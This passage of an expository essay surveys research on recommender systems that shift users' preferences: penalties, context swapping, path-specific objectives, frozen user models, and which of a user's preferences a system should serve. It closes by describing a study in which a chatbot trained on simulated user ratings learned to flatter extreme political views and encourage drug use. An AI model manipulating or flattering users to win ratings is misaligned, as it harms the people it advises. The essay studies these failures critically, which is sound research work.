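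Other researchers penalise particular harms, so they don't have to define a safe path for every taste. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model how recommendations affect people's tendency to consume harmful content. They look for policies that balance clicks against harm once users' interests have settled. In a film recommendation test that combined real data with simulated behaviour, their policies did better than the alternatives on both clicks and harm. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) balances clicks against polarisation using only click data, but its tests are also simulations. With either method, someone has to decide in advance what counts as harm, and the system can still change people in every other way.

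### A recommender that encourages people to stop

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference, describes a system that also balances engagement against a harm, in this case overuse. The system combines two modules. PutIn gains a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. PutOut gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use is prolonged. In the paired version, both modules learn from every interaction.

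Each simulated user has a habitual side, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, and a planning side, which considers consequences. Users can look after their well-being, wait, or use social media, where a short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one. Too much use leads to penalties later. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, and compared their designs with a recommender made of two PutIn modules.

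With that engagement-only recommender, users who found most of the content highly addictive mainly ended up in a pattern the researchers classify as addicted, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Combining PutIn with PutOut reduced addiction, but many users eventually left altogether, which would make the design hard for a company to accept. Slowing PutIn's learning helped because it gave PutOut time to adapt. The paired version did best, with more users alternating between social media and healthier activities, and the researchers report that it did not reduce engagement.

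The paper gives no effect sizes for these results, and some addiction persisted under difficult conditions. More importantly here, the system does not directly protect preferences. Someone who watches for twenty minutes a day can still become a conspiracy theorist over a year, while a person's tastes may stay the same despite six hours of viewing a day. Shorter sessions might reduce preference shift by reducing exposure, but Livella and colleagues did not measure that.

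### No test on real users

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a preference-shift penalty on real users. Companies do use other penalties in live recommenders. For example, Wang and colleagues describe how Pinterest penalises Pins that people abandon almost at once, but that penalty responds to a single disappointing click and has no baseline for what the user would otherwise have liked. Stray and colleagues came closer to the purpose of a preference-shift penalty when they tested alternative feeds for six months and found that the feeds reduced polarisation slightly. However, they measured attitudes and did not train a recommender to keep users near a safe path.

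A platform could test the penalty by randomly assigning people to a penalised recommender, an ordinary one or random recommendations, and later comparing their choices from the same random items. This would show whether the penalised group had, on average, stayed closer to natural shift, and how much the penalty reduced engagement. It would not show whether the penalty worked for any one person, because the platform cannot observe how that person would have changed under a different recommender. Some people receiving random recommendations would also leave, and they would probably differ from those who stayed.

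## Can the incentive be removed instead of penalised?

A penalty on preference shift adds an opposing incentive but leaves the original in place, so a large enough gain in engagement can still make changing users' preferences worthwhile. Engineers could instead give the system no credit for engagement it gains by changing those preferences. Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish a penalised system, which tries not to influence people's preferences, from a system without the credit, which doesn't try to influence them.

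The difference between penalising the incentive and removing it matters when people's tastes change for their own reasons. Suppose a cooking fan joins a chess club. If the penalty compares their current tastes with their old ones, the system gains by steering them back to cooking. A system that gets no credit for changes in taste has no incentive to turn anyone into a chess fan, or to stop them becoming one.

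Making the penalty heavier does not remove the incentive. In Carroll and colleagues' formula, if the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ add up to 1, the value of items to the user's present self cancels out, so the system gets no credit for how much users like items after their preferences have shifted. However, the score still depends on what the real user chooses. It is highest if that user keeps choosing things that their baseline selves would have valued, which gives the system an incentive to keep the user's tastes from changing.

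### Moving learners between copies

Krueger and colleagues tried to keep a learner from being rewarded for changing its users, using a method they call context swapping. The method trains several learners, one in each copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner changes the users in one copy, it has left by the time the change increases the reward, and the learner that replaces it gets the benefit.

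In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperation counts as failure, a learner that cooperates under swapping still loses half a point immediately, but the full point that follows goes to the learner that takes its place. Cooperating therefore gives a learner little advantage when an outer loop copies the highest scorers. Swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to near baseline in both unit tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners that still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the outer loop compared them after every step.

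With the outer loop running, swapping did not significantly change how fast or how far users shifted on the simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies start with identical users but then diverge, so the best article to show in one copy may be a poor choice in another.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain this more fully in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Learners eventually return to copies they have already changed, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. To cancel a recommendation's effect on users, each new copy would also have to match the users as they were just before that recommendation, but the copies have been drifting apart since the start. When they reran the simulation, swapping at first reduced the shift in preferences, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the learners more accurate, and preferences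 shifted further than they did without swapping.

A platform could assign each user to a different candidate model every day. A model would then gain no advantage in a test from lasting changes it made to users, because the other models would serve those users too. But the platform could no longer detect slow damage by comparing the models. Facebook's users became less active over two years when it demoted less of the clickbait in their feeds, and daily reassignment would have spread that drop in activity across all the models.

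### Cutting the path through the user

Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which calculate reward so that the system gets no credit for influencing delicate parts of the world. The designers first decide which parts are delicate, meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, since a company would struggle to say which beliefs its recommender should produce, and trying might be unethical. The rest of the world is the robust state, and the system can still earn reward by influencing it.

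In the causal diagrams described earlier, a recommendation can lead to later clicks by way of the user's preferences. A path-specific objective cuts that path. It scores a recommendation by the reward that would follow if the delicate state developed as it would have under some default action:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\,a}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $a$ is the action being considered, and $\pi$ is the policy the system follows afterwards. $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$ is the sequence of values the delicate state would have taken under the default action $\bar{a}$.

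In the earlier example, the user's growing taste for chess makes ten chess videos earn 6.2 clicks on average, against 5 for ten cooking videos. If training holds the chance of a click on chess at its starting level of 40%, ten chess videos score only 4, so training favours cooking. Even a system that could predict the change in taste perfectly would not score higher by causing it. The platform gives up an average of 1.2 clicks, the part of its engagement that depended on changing the user.

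Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The longer route takes too long and earns a reward of 1. The shorter route earns 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. The system can push them into the water, which clears the path but earns no reward itself.

| Behaviour | Ordinary reward | Reward if the person's position stays fixed | Ordinary reward minus 11 for barging |
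|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The person's position is the delicate state. If the score assumes that the person is still on the path, the system gains nothing by taking the short way, so it takes the long way. A penalty of 11 for barging also works, but a penalty of 8 would leave barging worth 2, which is more than the long way is worth. The designer therefore has to know how much the system could gain before choosing a penalty, but doesn't need that number to hold the person's position fixed in the score.

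The system can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. If the person falls in for some other reason, the system makes its next decision from their new position and takes the short way. To test this, the researchers gave the system a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident. Its ordinary reward averaged 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. A recommender could recommend chess content to a user who has become interested in chess, without having tried to create that interest.

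Apart from the wasted step, though, this system loses nothing by barging. The objective removes the incentive to push people into the river but gives the system no incentive to be careful around them.

### Choosing the default

Designers need some way to work out how preferences would have developed by default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three.

The most principled option is a policy baseline. Designers pick a policy they trust, such as random recommendations, and simulate how users' preferences would develop under it. If they can't simulate users well enough, they can use a state baseline, a simple rule for how preferences tend to change, such as a gradual loss of interest in any topic. The crudest option is a fixed state, which assumes that preferences stay as they are. It makes sense when designers can record users' initial preferences and expect them to change little.

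Under all three, the default must not depend, even indirectly, on the action that the system is evaluating. Otherwise an action could score higher because it shifts users' preferences, and the incentive to shift them would return.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty uses similar baselines, but it lowers the recommender's score when the real user departs from them. A path-specific objective scores the recommender on the clicks of a hypothetical baseline user, so changes in the real user don't affect the score.

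### A test on the simulated news site

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three defaults on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' interests as delicate but left loyalty in the robust state, because they considered it fair for a site to win regular readers by serving them well.

The outer loop now scored recommenders as if users' interests had followed one of three default courses. The policy baseline used the interests users would have had under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the fixed state kept everyone's starting interests.

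Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in interests, and the policy baseline did marginally better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

Interests continued to drift, however. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see.

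The experiment changed only how the outer loop chose between recommenders, each of which was already learning from immediate responses. It is therefore most relevant to companies that choose models by long-term results such as retention. It provides little evidence of how well the method would restrain a system that plans many steps ahead, like the one that polarised simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment. The researchers also knew users' exact interests and the rule by which those interests changed, whereas a company would have to estimate both. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a path-specific objective on a live recommender.

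The method could also help detect user tampering. A system trained with a path-specific objective is close to $\pi'$, the comparison policy that learns as if recommendations had no effect on preferences. A company with a good enough user model could train one system with the objective and another without it, then look for situations where their recommendations differ.

### Are the side effects harmless?

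Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when handled at random, or even when used as a mallet.

They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. The experiment on X's feed changed opinions on current issues but not attachment to a party, so some political beliefs may be much more stable than others.

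It is hard to prove that a state is stable, although a single example can show that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. A recommender that optimises only for the next click would still show it. Ward and colleagues accept that, for this reason, path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers or filter bubbles, and that adding a penalty would bring back some of the bad incentives.

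Kanwal and Tran's proposed limit on preference shift would apply to drift whatever its cause. Used alone, it leaves the incentive in place, so a system that benefits from influencing people could shift their preferences right up to the limit. Combining the limit with a path-specific objective would partly address both the drift and the incentive. Near the limit, though, the system might have to steer users back towards the baseline, which is also deliberate influence.

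Another difficulty arises when the delicate state is closely tied to something the system may still influence for reward. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents. One opponent carries an expensive, flashy sword that is no better than a cheap one. The new player loses, decides that the sword made the difference, and buys one.

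The designers could score each match by what the player would have bought if their ranking of the swords had not changed. If nothing else changes along with the ranking, this removes the benefit of misleading the player. But a match also teaches the player about the game, and the score still counts purchases that result from what they learned. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if the player's knowledge and rankings carry information about each other, the system can learn to act as if it were manipulating the rankings. In reply, researchers who worked on the original proposal agreed that a system with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect.

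The same could happen in a feed. Suppose a platform treats political opinions as delicate but the list of accounts a user follows as robust. The system would get full credit for persuading a user to follow activists whose posts bring that user back every day. If those posts then changed the user's opinions, the objective would have failed to protect them. Treating the follow list as delicate too would close this route, but the system would then get no credit for helping people find accounts they enjoy.

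### Why experiments can't supply the missing reward

Computing a path-specific objective requires knowing how much reward an action would bring if it had all its usual effects except those on preferences. Experiments generally can't measure this, except for effects over a single step.

Suppose a chess video leads someone to subscribe to a chess channel. The subscription increases clicks directly, through notifications, and indirectly, by making the person fonder of chess. If the subscription is part of the robust state and the taste for chess is delicate, the objective depends on how often someone would click if they had subscribed but their taste had developed as though they hadn't. A platform can randomly show the video to some people and withhold it from others, but nobody in either group will be in that condition.

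Researchers can calculate the answer in a simulation, or estimate it for real users using assumptions they can't fully test. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as the default doesn't depend on the system's action. A bad estimate might make recommendations worse, but it wouldn't reward the system for changing people.

### Freezing a model of the user

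*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) and its successor, *Agent Incentives*, had earlier proposed the simplest version of this idea, which is to train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The user's real opinions can change, but the model stays frozen, so the recommender gets no extra reward for changing them.

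This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If it learned from people whose earlier recommendations had already changed them, it may treat the effects of those recommendations as part of their preferences. In the chess example, someone who has just watched three chess videos clicks on the next one 55% of the time. A model that learned this from the logs and takes recent viewing as an input would predict 6.2 clicks from ten chess videos. The incentive to convert the user would then be the same as before, even though the model was frozen.

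*Discovering Agents* shows that this criticism applies to incentive diagrams in general. If people reacted differently to recommendations, their past clicks would differ, so the model would learn different predictions and training would produce a different recommender. By the paper's definition, such a system influences people in a goal-directed way, even though the original diagram shows no incentive to do so. Two systems with the same diagram can differ in this respect, depending on where the model's training data came from. The paper concludes that a diagram is a reliable guide to incentives only if no mechanism in it, apart from the one behind the system's own decisions, depends on how another mechanism works. A click model trained on users' past reactions violates this condition.

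Carey and colleagues suggested using a model that assumes posts don't affect one another, or training it on data from users who each saw only one post. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objected that the assumption is false in practice, and that one post per user would leave so little useful data that recommendations might become much worse.

### Borrowing remedies from reward tampering

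Kasirzadeh and Evans considered four existing remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward functions. Three assume that the hidden quantities in the reward function have no direct effect on what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet this condition, because the hidden quantity is the user's preferences, which produce the clicks the system observes. If engineers removed the clicks from its observations, it could no longer learn which recommendations worked.

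Path-specific objectives do not need this assumption. In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, the delicate state can affect everything else. Wherever it does, the objective uses the state's default course instead of its actual one. However, this requires designers to estimate outcomes under mixed conditions that no experiment can produce.

The fourth remedy is the frozen model, which Kasirzadeh and Evans think could work for recommenders in principle. Their main worry is that it would go out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own, a recommender that follows the old model will keep showing them little about it. Designers could update the model or include natural change in the default, but they would first have to distinguish changes that would have happened anyway from those the recommender caused.

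Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest another design that combines separate models for the groups with an interest in the recommendations, such as users, creators and society at large. Only the models for groups other than users would use reinforcement learning. The user model could keep learning from real clicks, so its predictions would reflect a new interest in politics, but it would not be rewarded for creating one. This works only if the other groups' long-term interests don't depend on the user's preferences. A reinforcement learning model for creators would probably fail that condition, since creators gain when casual viewers become fans.

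## Should a system serve a user's earlier or later preferences?

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper on changing reward functions with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. To do what Alice wants, the assistant has to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

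Every remedy for preference shift requires a choice about which of the user's preferences to serve. A frozen model of the user scores recommendations by the tastes the user had when engineers trained the model. A myopic recommender uses the user's tastes at the moment of the click. The penalty on preference shift counts the user's present and initial preferences together with their natural preferences, meaning those they would have had without the recommender's influence.

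In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which version of the user's preferences should count. They assume the system knows how every version of the user would rate everything, so none of the failures below comes from poor data.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning people into users who are easier to please |
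| Final | The user's at the end, applied to every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The user's at the start | The system gets no credit for new preferences | Can trap people in old preferences, or change them anyway |
| Natural-shift | Those the user would have had without the system | Allows for ordinary change | Gives up on improving that course, and can still reward harmful influence |
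| Constrained | The user's at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Rules out influence | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The user's now, for the next step only | Ignores any later gain from changing people | Can still reward clickbait, and plans badly |
| Privileged | Those of one version the designer thinks is right | Works if the designer chooses well | Someone has to choose, and the system may still move the user away from that version |
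| Unanimous | Those of every version the user could become | No version does worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

One reason to serve a user's later preferences is that people learn from experience. But suppose an assistant trained to maximise Alice's later satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help. Her contentment is weak evidence that the assistant did right, because the assistant produced it. Still, a system that disregarded everything people think after they change would also disregard the gratitude of someone it had helped to stop smoking.

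### The unhappy poet

A system that serves users' initial preferences can still have an incentive to create new ones, even though it gets no credit for satisfying them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life and rate every step of it at −10.

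Suppose Derek now rates each year as a poet at 10 and each year of his present life at 0 (these two figures are invented), and each step is a year. Five years of poetry score 50 by his initial preferences and −50 by the ratings he would give at the time. A system trained on his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. This changes his preferences, because living as a poet makes him dislike it. Even if he came to rate each year of poetry at −1,000, the system would still score the five years at 50, using his initial preferences.

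The natural-shift standard doesn't help, because Derek would go on dreaming of poetry if left alone, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. Even the equal-weight penalty from the 2022 paper, which counts his misery as a poet, would favour poetry. His initial and natural preferences together outweigh the misery, so each year as a poet would score 10 + 10 − 10 = 10, against 0 for his present life.

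A defender of initial preferences could reply that Derek knew poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway. People give up happiness for causes and careers, and an assistant that refused to help would be deciding for him that happiness matters more. This is a good reason to help him start, but a much weaker reason to keep him writing in the fifth year, when he wants to stop. On a smaller scale, someone might ask a feed for every story about a war and come to dread opening the app, while a system scored on the original request keeps supplying the stories.

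The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is to take a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. If Derek's earlier self has weight $w$ and his later self has the rest, a year of poetry is worth

$$10w - 10(1 - w)$$

which is positive only if $w$ is more than one half. So the answer depends entirely on the weights. Carroll and colleagues consider the approach a significant step forward, but they point out that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans. In Pettigrew's favour, the simpler rules don't avoid weights either. Serving only initial preferences gives the earlier self a weight of one and the later self a weight of zero, and it isn't obvious why that should be the default.

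### Lock-in

Serving initial preferences can also stop people from changing when they otherwise would. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system trained on his initial preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him back if he lost interest. Retraining the system on his current preferences might not help, because by then Bob would say he was happy as he was.

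A more elaborate example involves a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes. Doing a task makes the player like it more, and after putting a single onion in a pot, they would like that task as much as delivering. They would then spend less time on deliveries, which would lower the robot's score, which is based on the player's initial tastes. The robot therefore has a reason to block the player from using an onion, even when the onion would earn points in the game.

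Lock-in can be gentler than this. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants that hold people back simply by reflecting their past. Each assistant keeps an estimate, $M$, of its user's values, $V$, and updates it at a rate $\lambda$:

$$M_{t+1} = (1 - \lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

At every step the assistant pulls the user towards that estimate by $\alpha(M_t - V_t)$. The user also learns from experience, which pulls them by $w(E_t - V_t)$ towards $E$, the values that would serve them best in current conditions. Friends and random exploration have effects too. If we leave those out and let conditions change at a steady rate, the rules imply that the user's values eventually trail behind conditions by

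$$\frac{1 + \alpha/\lambda}{w}$$

steps. Take a step to be a year and $w$ to be 0.5. Someone without an assistant trails by two years. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an assistant that updates quickly ($\lambda = 0.5$) increases the lag to four years, and one that updates slowly ($\lambda = 0.1$) increases it to twelve. The people in this model may not notice, because they rely on an assistant more when its estimate matches their values, however outdated both are.

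Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change. But the model measures only how well someone's values fit their surroundings, and they accept that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. In a society that was becoming crueller, a lag of twelve years might be good.

Some people also want to be held to their earlier preferences. Unlike Bob, Alice chose the restriction herself. She expected to be tempted, so she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests. An assistant that always followed her latest instruction would be useless to her.

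### Who would choose a random feed?

Scoring a system by the preferences people would have had without it avoids the simplest kind of lock-in, because those preferences can change. But for recommenders, someone has to decide what "without it" means. The 2022 penalty by Carroll and colleagues uses random recommendations to approximate a user who could take in the whole catalogue.

A random feed only roughly approximates being able to see everything. A person who could see everything would ignore most of it, whereas someone with a random feed has to choose from whatever turns up. Hardly anyone would pick such a feed for themselves. The feed also depends on what the catalogue contains. If half of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, about half of a random feed will be too, and creators may have made so many of these videos because earlier recommenders promoted them.

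Studies of how much platforms amplify content have used other baselines, including a chronological feed, a different recommender and no platform at all. These can give quite different answers. A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, which the algorithm also appeared to have changed in the experiment on X. A baseline of no platform compares the feed with television, friends and whatever else would fill the time.

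Even if researchers could estimate the natural course perfectly, it would be unclear why a system should respect it. People left to themselves can become addicted to gambling or absorb the prejudices of those around them. Kanwal and Tran, whose own proposal also uses a baseline, accept that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is not enough when their existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence.

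Carroll and colleagues argue that a system is unlikely to do anything terrible if it stays close to natural shift, the way users' preferences would change without the recommender. They do not claim that natural shift is good. A platform that steers someone into gambling also differs morally from one that fails to prevent it. These points support using natural shift to estimate how a recommender has changed people's preferences, but they don't show that people would be better off without the change.

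### When influence is the point

A good maths tutor makes a bored pupil more interested in maths. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions try to change what people want. Aristotle thought moral education should train desire through habit, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less appealing. They also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal conditions shape what people want from work or expect from others, so taking those preferences at face value can perpetuate the inequality. Carroll and colleagues say that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

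Their unanimous objective, which they call ParetoUD, allows some influence of this kind. A policy $\pi$ passes only if every version of the person that could come about rates its results at least as highly as those of doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by version $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The designer then picks a passing policy for which any other passing policy that is better for one version is worse for another.

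In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but would still think, as Taylor does now, that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career, even though each would change what Taylor wants.

Agreement like this is rare. Diana objects to nudges while she is tired, so under this rule her AI trainer has to leave her on the couch, even if she would be glad of the nudge afterwards. The default action is optimal under this objective in four of the paper's five main worked examples. Kanwal and Tran complain that in practice it would often mean recommending inaction. Carroll and colleagues had already acknowledged this weakness in their 2024 paper. They suggested that if a system has no action that every version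 of a person would accept, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

That suggestion is harder to apply to a recommender because it always has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as equivalent to doing nothing, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The unanimous objective therefore needs a baseline as well.

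The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 for a looser test, under which a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Diana's trainer would pass this test. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a nudge might work by manipulating the person who later judges it, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. This requirement protects Bob, but it also rules out help that people come to appreciate only after receiving it.

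There are also practical reasons for caution. A company allowed to change people for their own good will usually decide what is good for them, and only some changes earn it money. Some people also dislike the idea. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or expected bias. But someone who objects to a chatbot pushing its opinions may be happy for a language app to make them fonder of Spanish. Respondents sometimes added similar exceptions to other preferences, such as allowing rude language if a user asked for it.

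### Asking people how they want to change

Designers could try to find out which preferences users want to have, such as whether a pupil wants to enjoy maths or another user wants not to believe in conspiracies. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether an AI system should follow someone's changed moral judgement depends on why it changed. Later answers deserve more weight if they come from better deliberation, but designers might ignore them if the person had stopped considering all the information. On this view, the timing of a preference matters less than how the person came to have it.

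Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, similarly distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They say researchers should study people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) and their preferences about how their preferences change.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) applies this to recommenders. A person can like a film but wish they didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike something but wish they liked it, as one author does with mushrooms. A recommender would act against a person's wishes if it turned them into a fan of films they were trying to give up, or if it kept the mushroom-hater away from mushroom recipes to leave their tastes alone.

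People may also accept a change from one source and reject the same change from another. Someone might be pleased to discover opera by exploring a catalogue but resent learning that a company had planned the discovery. Ashton and Franklin think the problem with manipulation is the lack of permission. They don't think manipulation has to be secret, since people can know exactly how a feed influences them and still be manipulated by it.

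They propose consent as a remedy. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users a list of the preferences it has inferred. A user who saw "1970s musicals" on the list could say this was a passing mood, and the system would disregard those clicks.

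Correcting a list is practical, but asking users' permission for each change in their preferences is much harder. One video rarely changes anybody, so the request would have to cover months of recommendations. The system would also need to forecast their effect, and researchers have so far tested such forecasts mainly on simulated users. People are also limited in what they can agree to in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that some experiences change people so deeply that they cannot know beforehand what the result will be like. This might apply to changes in religion or politics, though not to changes in taste in cookery videos.

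Ashton and Franklin themselves raise another objection, that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy those. They don't know how easy this would be. Their best defence is that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A new burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. If most influence is on ordinary preferences, meta-preferences are still a useful standard, though rewarding a system for satisfying them would create a new incentive to manipulate them.

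Asking users also demands effort from them, as does steering a feed through ordinary behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who decide rationally whether to engage with an item but impulsively how long to stay. They can teach the algorithm what they want by refusing tempting items, but this is worthwhile only for users who care enough about better recommendations later to give up some enjoyment now. The others end up serving the algorithm's objective. In the model, a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button with no other benefit, makes steering worthwhile for people who look less far ahead. This shows how people could express a standing wish more easily, but because the model treats their interests as fixed, it doesn't show whether a year of recommendations would change that wish.

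### Limiting the size of the change

The limit on preference shift that Kanwal and Tran propose in *Constructive Alignment* does not require designers to identify the right preferences. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, $\pi_0$ a baseline policy and $\theta_t$ the person's preferences at step $t$. The influence at that step is the distance, $d$, between the preferences expected under the two policies:

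$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

The system has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

where $B$ is a total budget for influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change. As written, though, it limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any time, so a system could make the whole permitted change in a single step. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If $B$ is 20, a teacher who gives a pupil a permanent liking for maths, one unit above the baseline, exceeds the budget after 20 steps, even if nothing changes after the first. And because the formula compares averages, a system with an even chance of pushing someone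 left or right could register no influence. Designers could fix these problems by limiting how much the gap changes from one step to the next and by measuring the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Kanwal and Tran let it vary with the setting, so designers might use minimal intervention as the baseline for a social feed and a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system. This deals with the case of the pupil, since a good human tutor would also have made maths more appealing. But whoever chooses the baseline decides how much influence doesn't count towards the limit. A company that used its current recommender as the baseline could keep all the influence it already had. If it then updated the baseline with every release, users' preferences could shift a very long way without any release exceeding the limit.

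Kanwal and Tran make this limit more plausible by combining it with other conditions. One is that people should endorse what happened to them when they look back. On its own, this condition has the same weakness as relying on final preferences, because the system may have shaped the people whose endorsement it seeks. A limit on influence reduces that risk by keeping people fairly close to who they would otherwise have been.

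Another condition is that a system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that affect what people want. This would rule out converting Bob with false conspiracy theories, without requiring designers to decide whether to satisfy his earlier or later preferences. It would still allow a company to turn cooking fans into chess fans, since people can come to enjoy chess without acquiring false beliefs.

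## What does the recommender case show about other AI trained on human feedback?

A chatbot can change what people want, as a feed can, and its developers may also train it on people's reactions. Whether it could gain from changing its users depends on whose reactions the developers use.

To build a chatbot, developers usually start with a language model trained on a large amount of text, then adjust it with feedback. In the standard method, paid annotators compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that the second model scores highly. Most of these annotators are not the people the chatbot later advises. If it persuades a user to quit their job, that user's new outlook doesn't affect the annotators' choices. The people the chatbot influences do help train it when the company also uses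 their reactions, such as a thumbs-up, as feedback.

The table compares such a chatbot with a recommender and with a coding model that learns from automatic marking.

| | Recommender | Chatbot that learns from users' reactions | Coding model with an automatic grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | Users, by clicking, watching or leaving | Users, by rating replies or continuing to chat | A program, for example by running tests |
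| Does the system influence the people it learns from? | Yes | Yes | No, the grader is not a person |
| How often new versions reach users | Every few minutes in the fastest systems | Every month or few months | Varies, but users' reactions play no part |
| Optimisation horizon | From one item to a week or more | Often a single reply | One task, which may take many steps |
| Available actions | Choosing existing items | Writing any reply, sometimes with a memory of the user | Writing code and using software tools |

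Yandex Music updates its model every ten minutes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. A chatbot therefore has fewer chances to learn from people it has already changed. Between updates, it can still adapt to a user through the conversation and any stored memories, as a recommender adapts when a new click enters the user's history.

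The chatbot's main advantage over a recommender is its wider range of actions. A recommender can interest someone in chess only if somebody has already made a suitable video. A chatbot can write an argument for that particular person, answer their objections and bring up something they mentioned last week.

An AI system trained on human feedback can earn a good rating by telling people what they already want to hear, misleading them about what it has done, or changing what they want. Only the last of these resembles user tampering, but most of the evidence from language models concerns flattery and deception.

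### Training on simulated users

The closest experiment is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

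In two of the four settings tested, the chatbot learned to tell users what they wanted to hear. When they asked political questions, it agreed strongly with their views, however extreme. When they told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, it encouraged them to give in.

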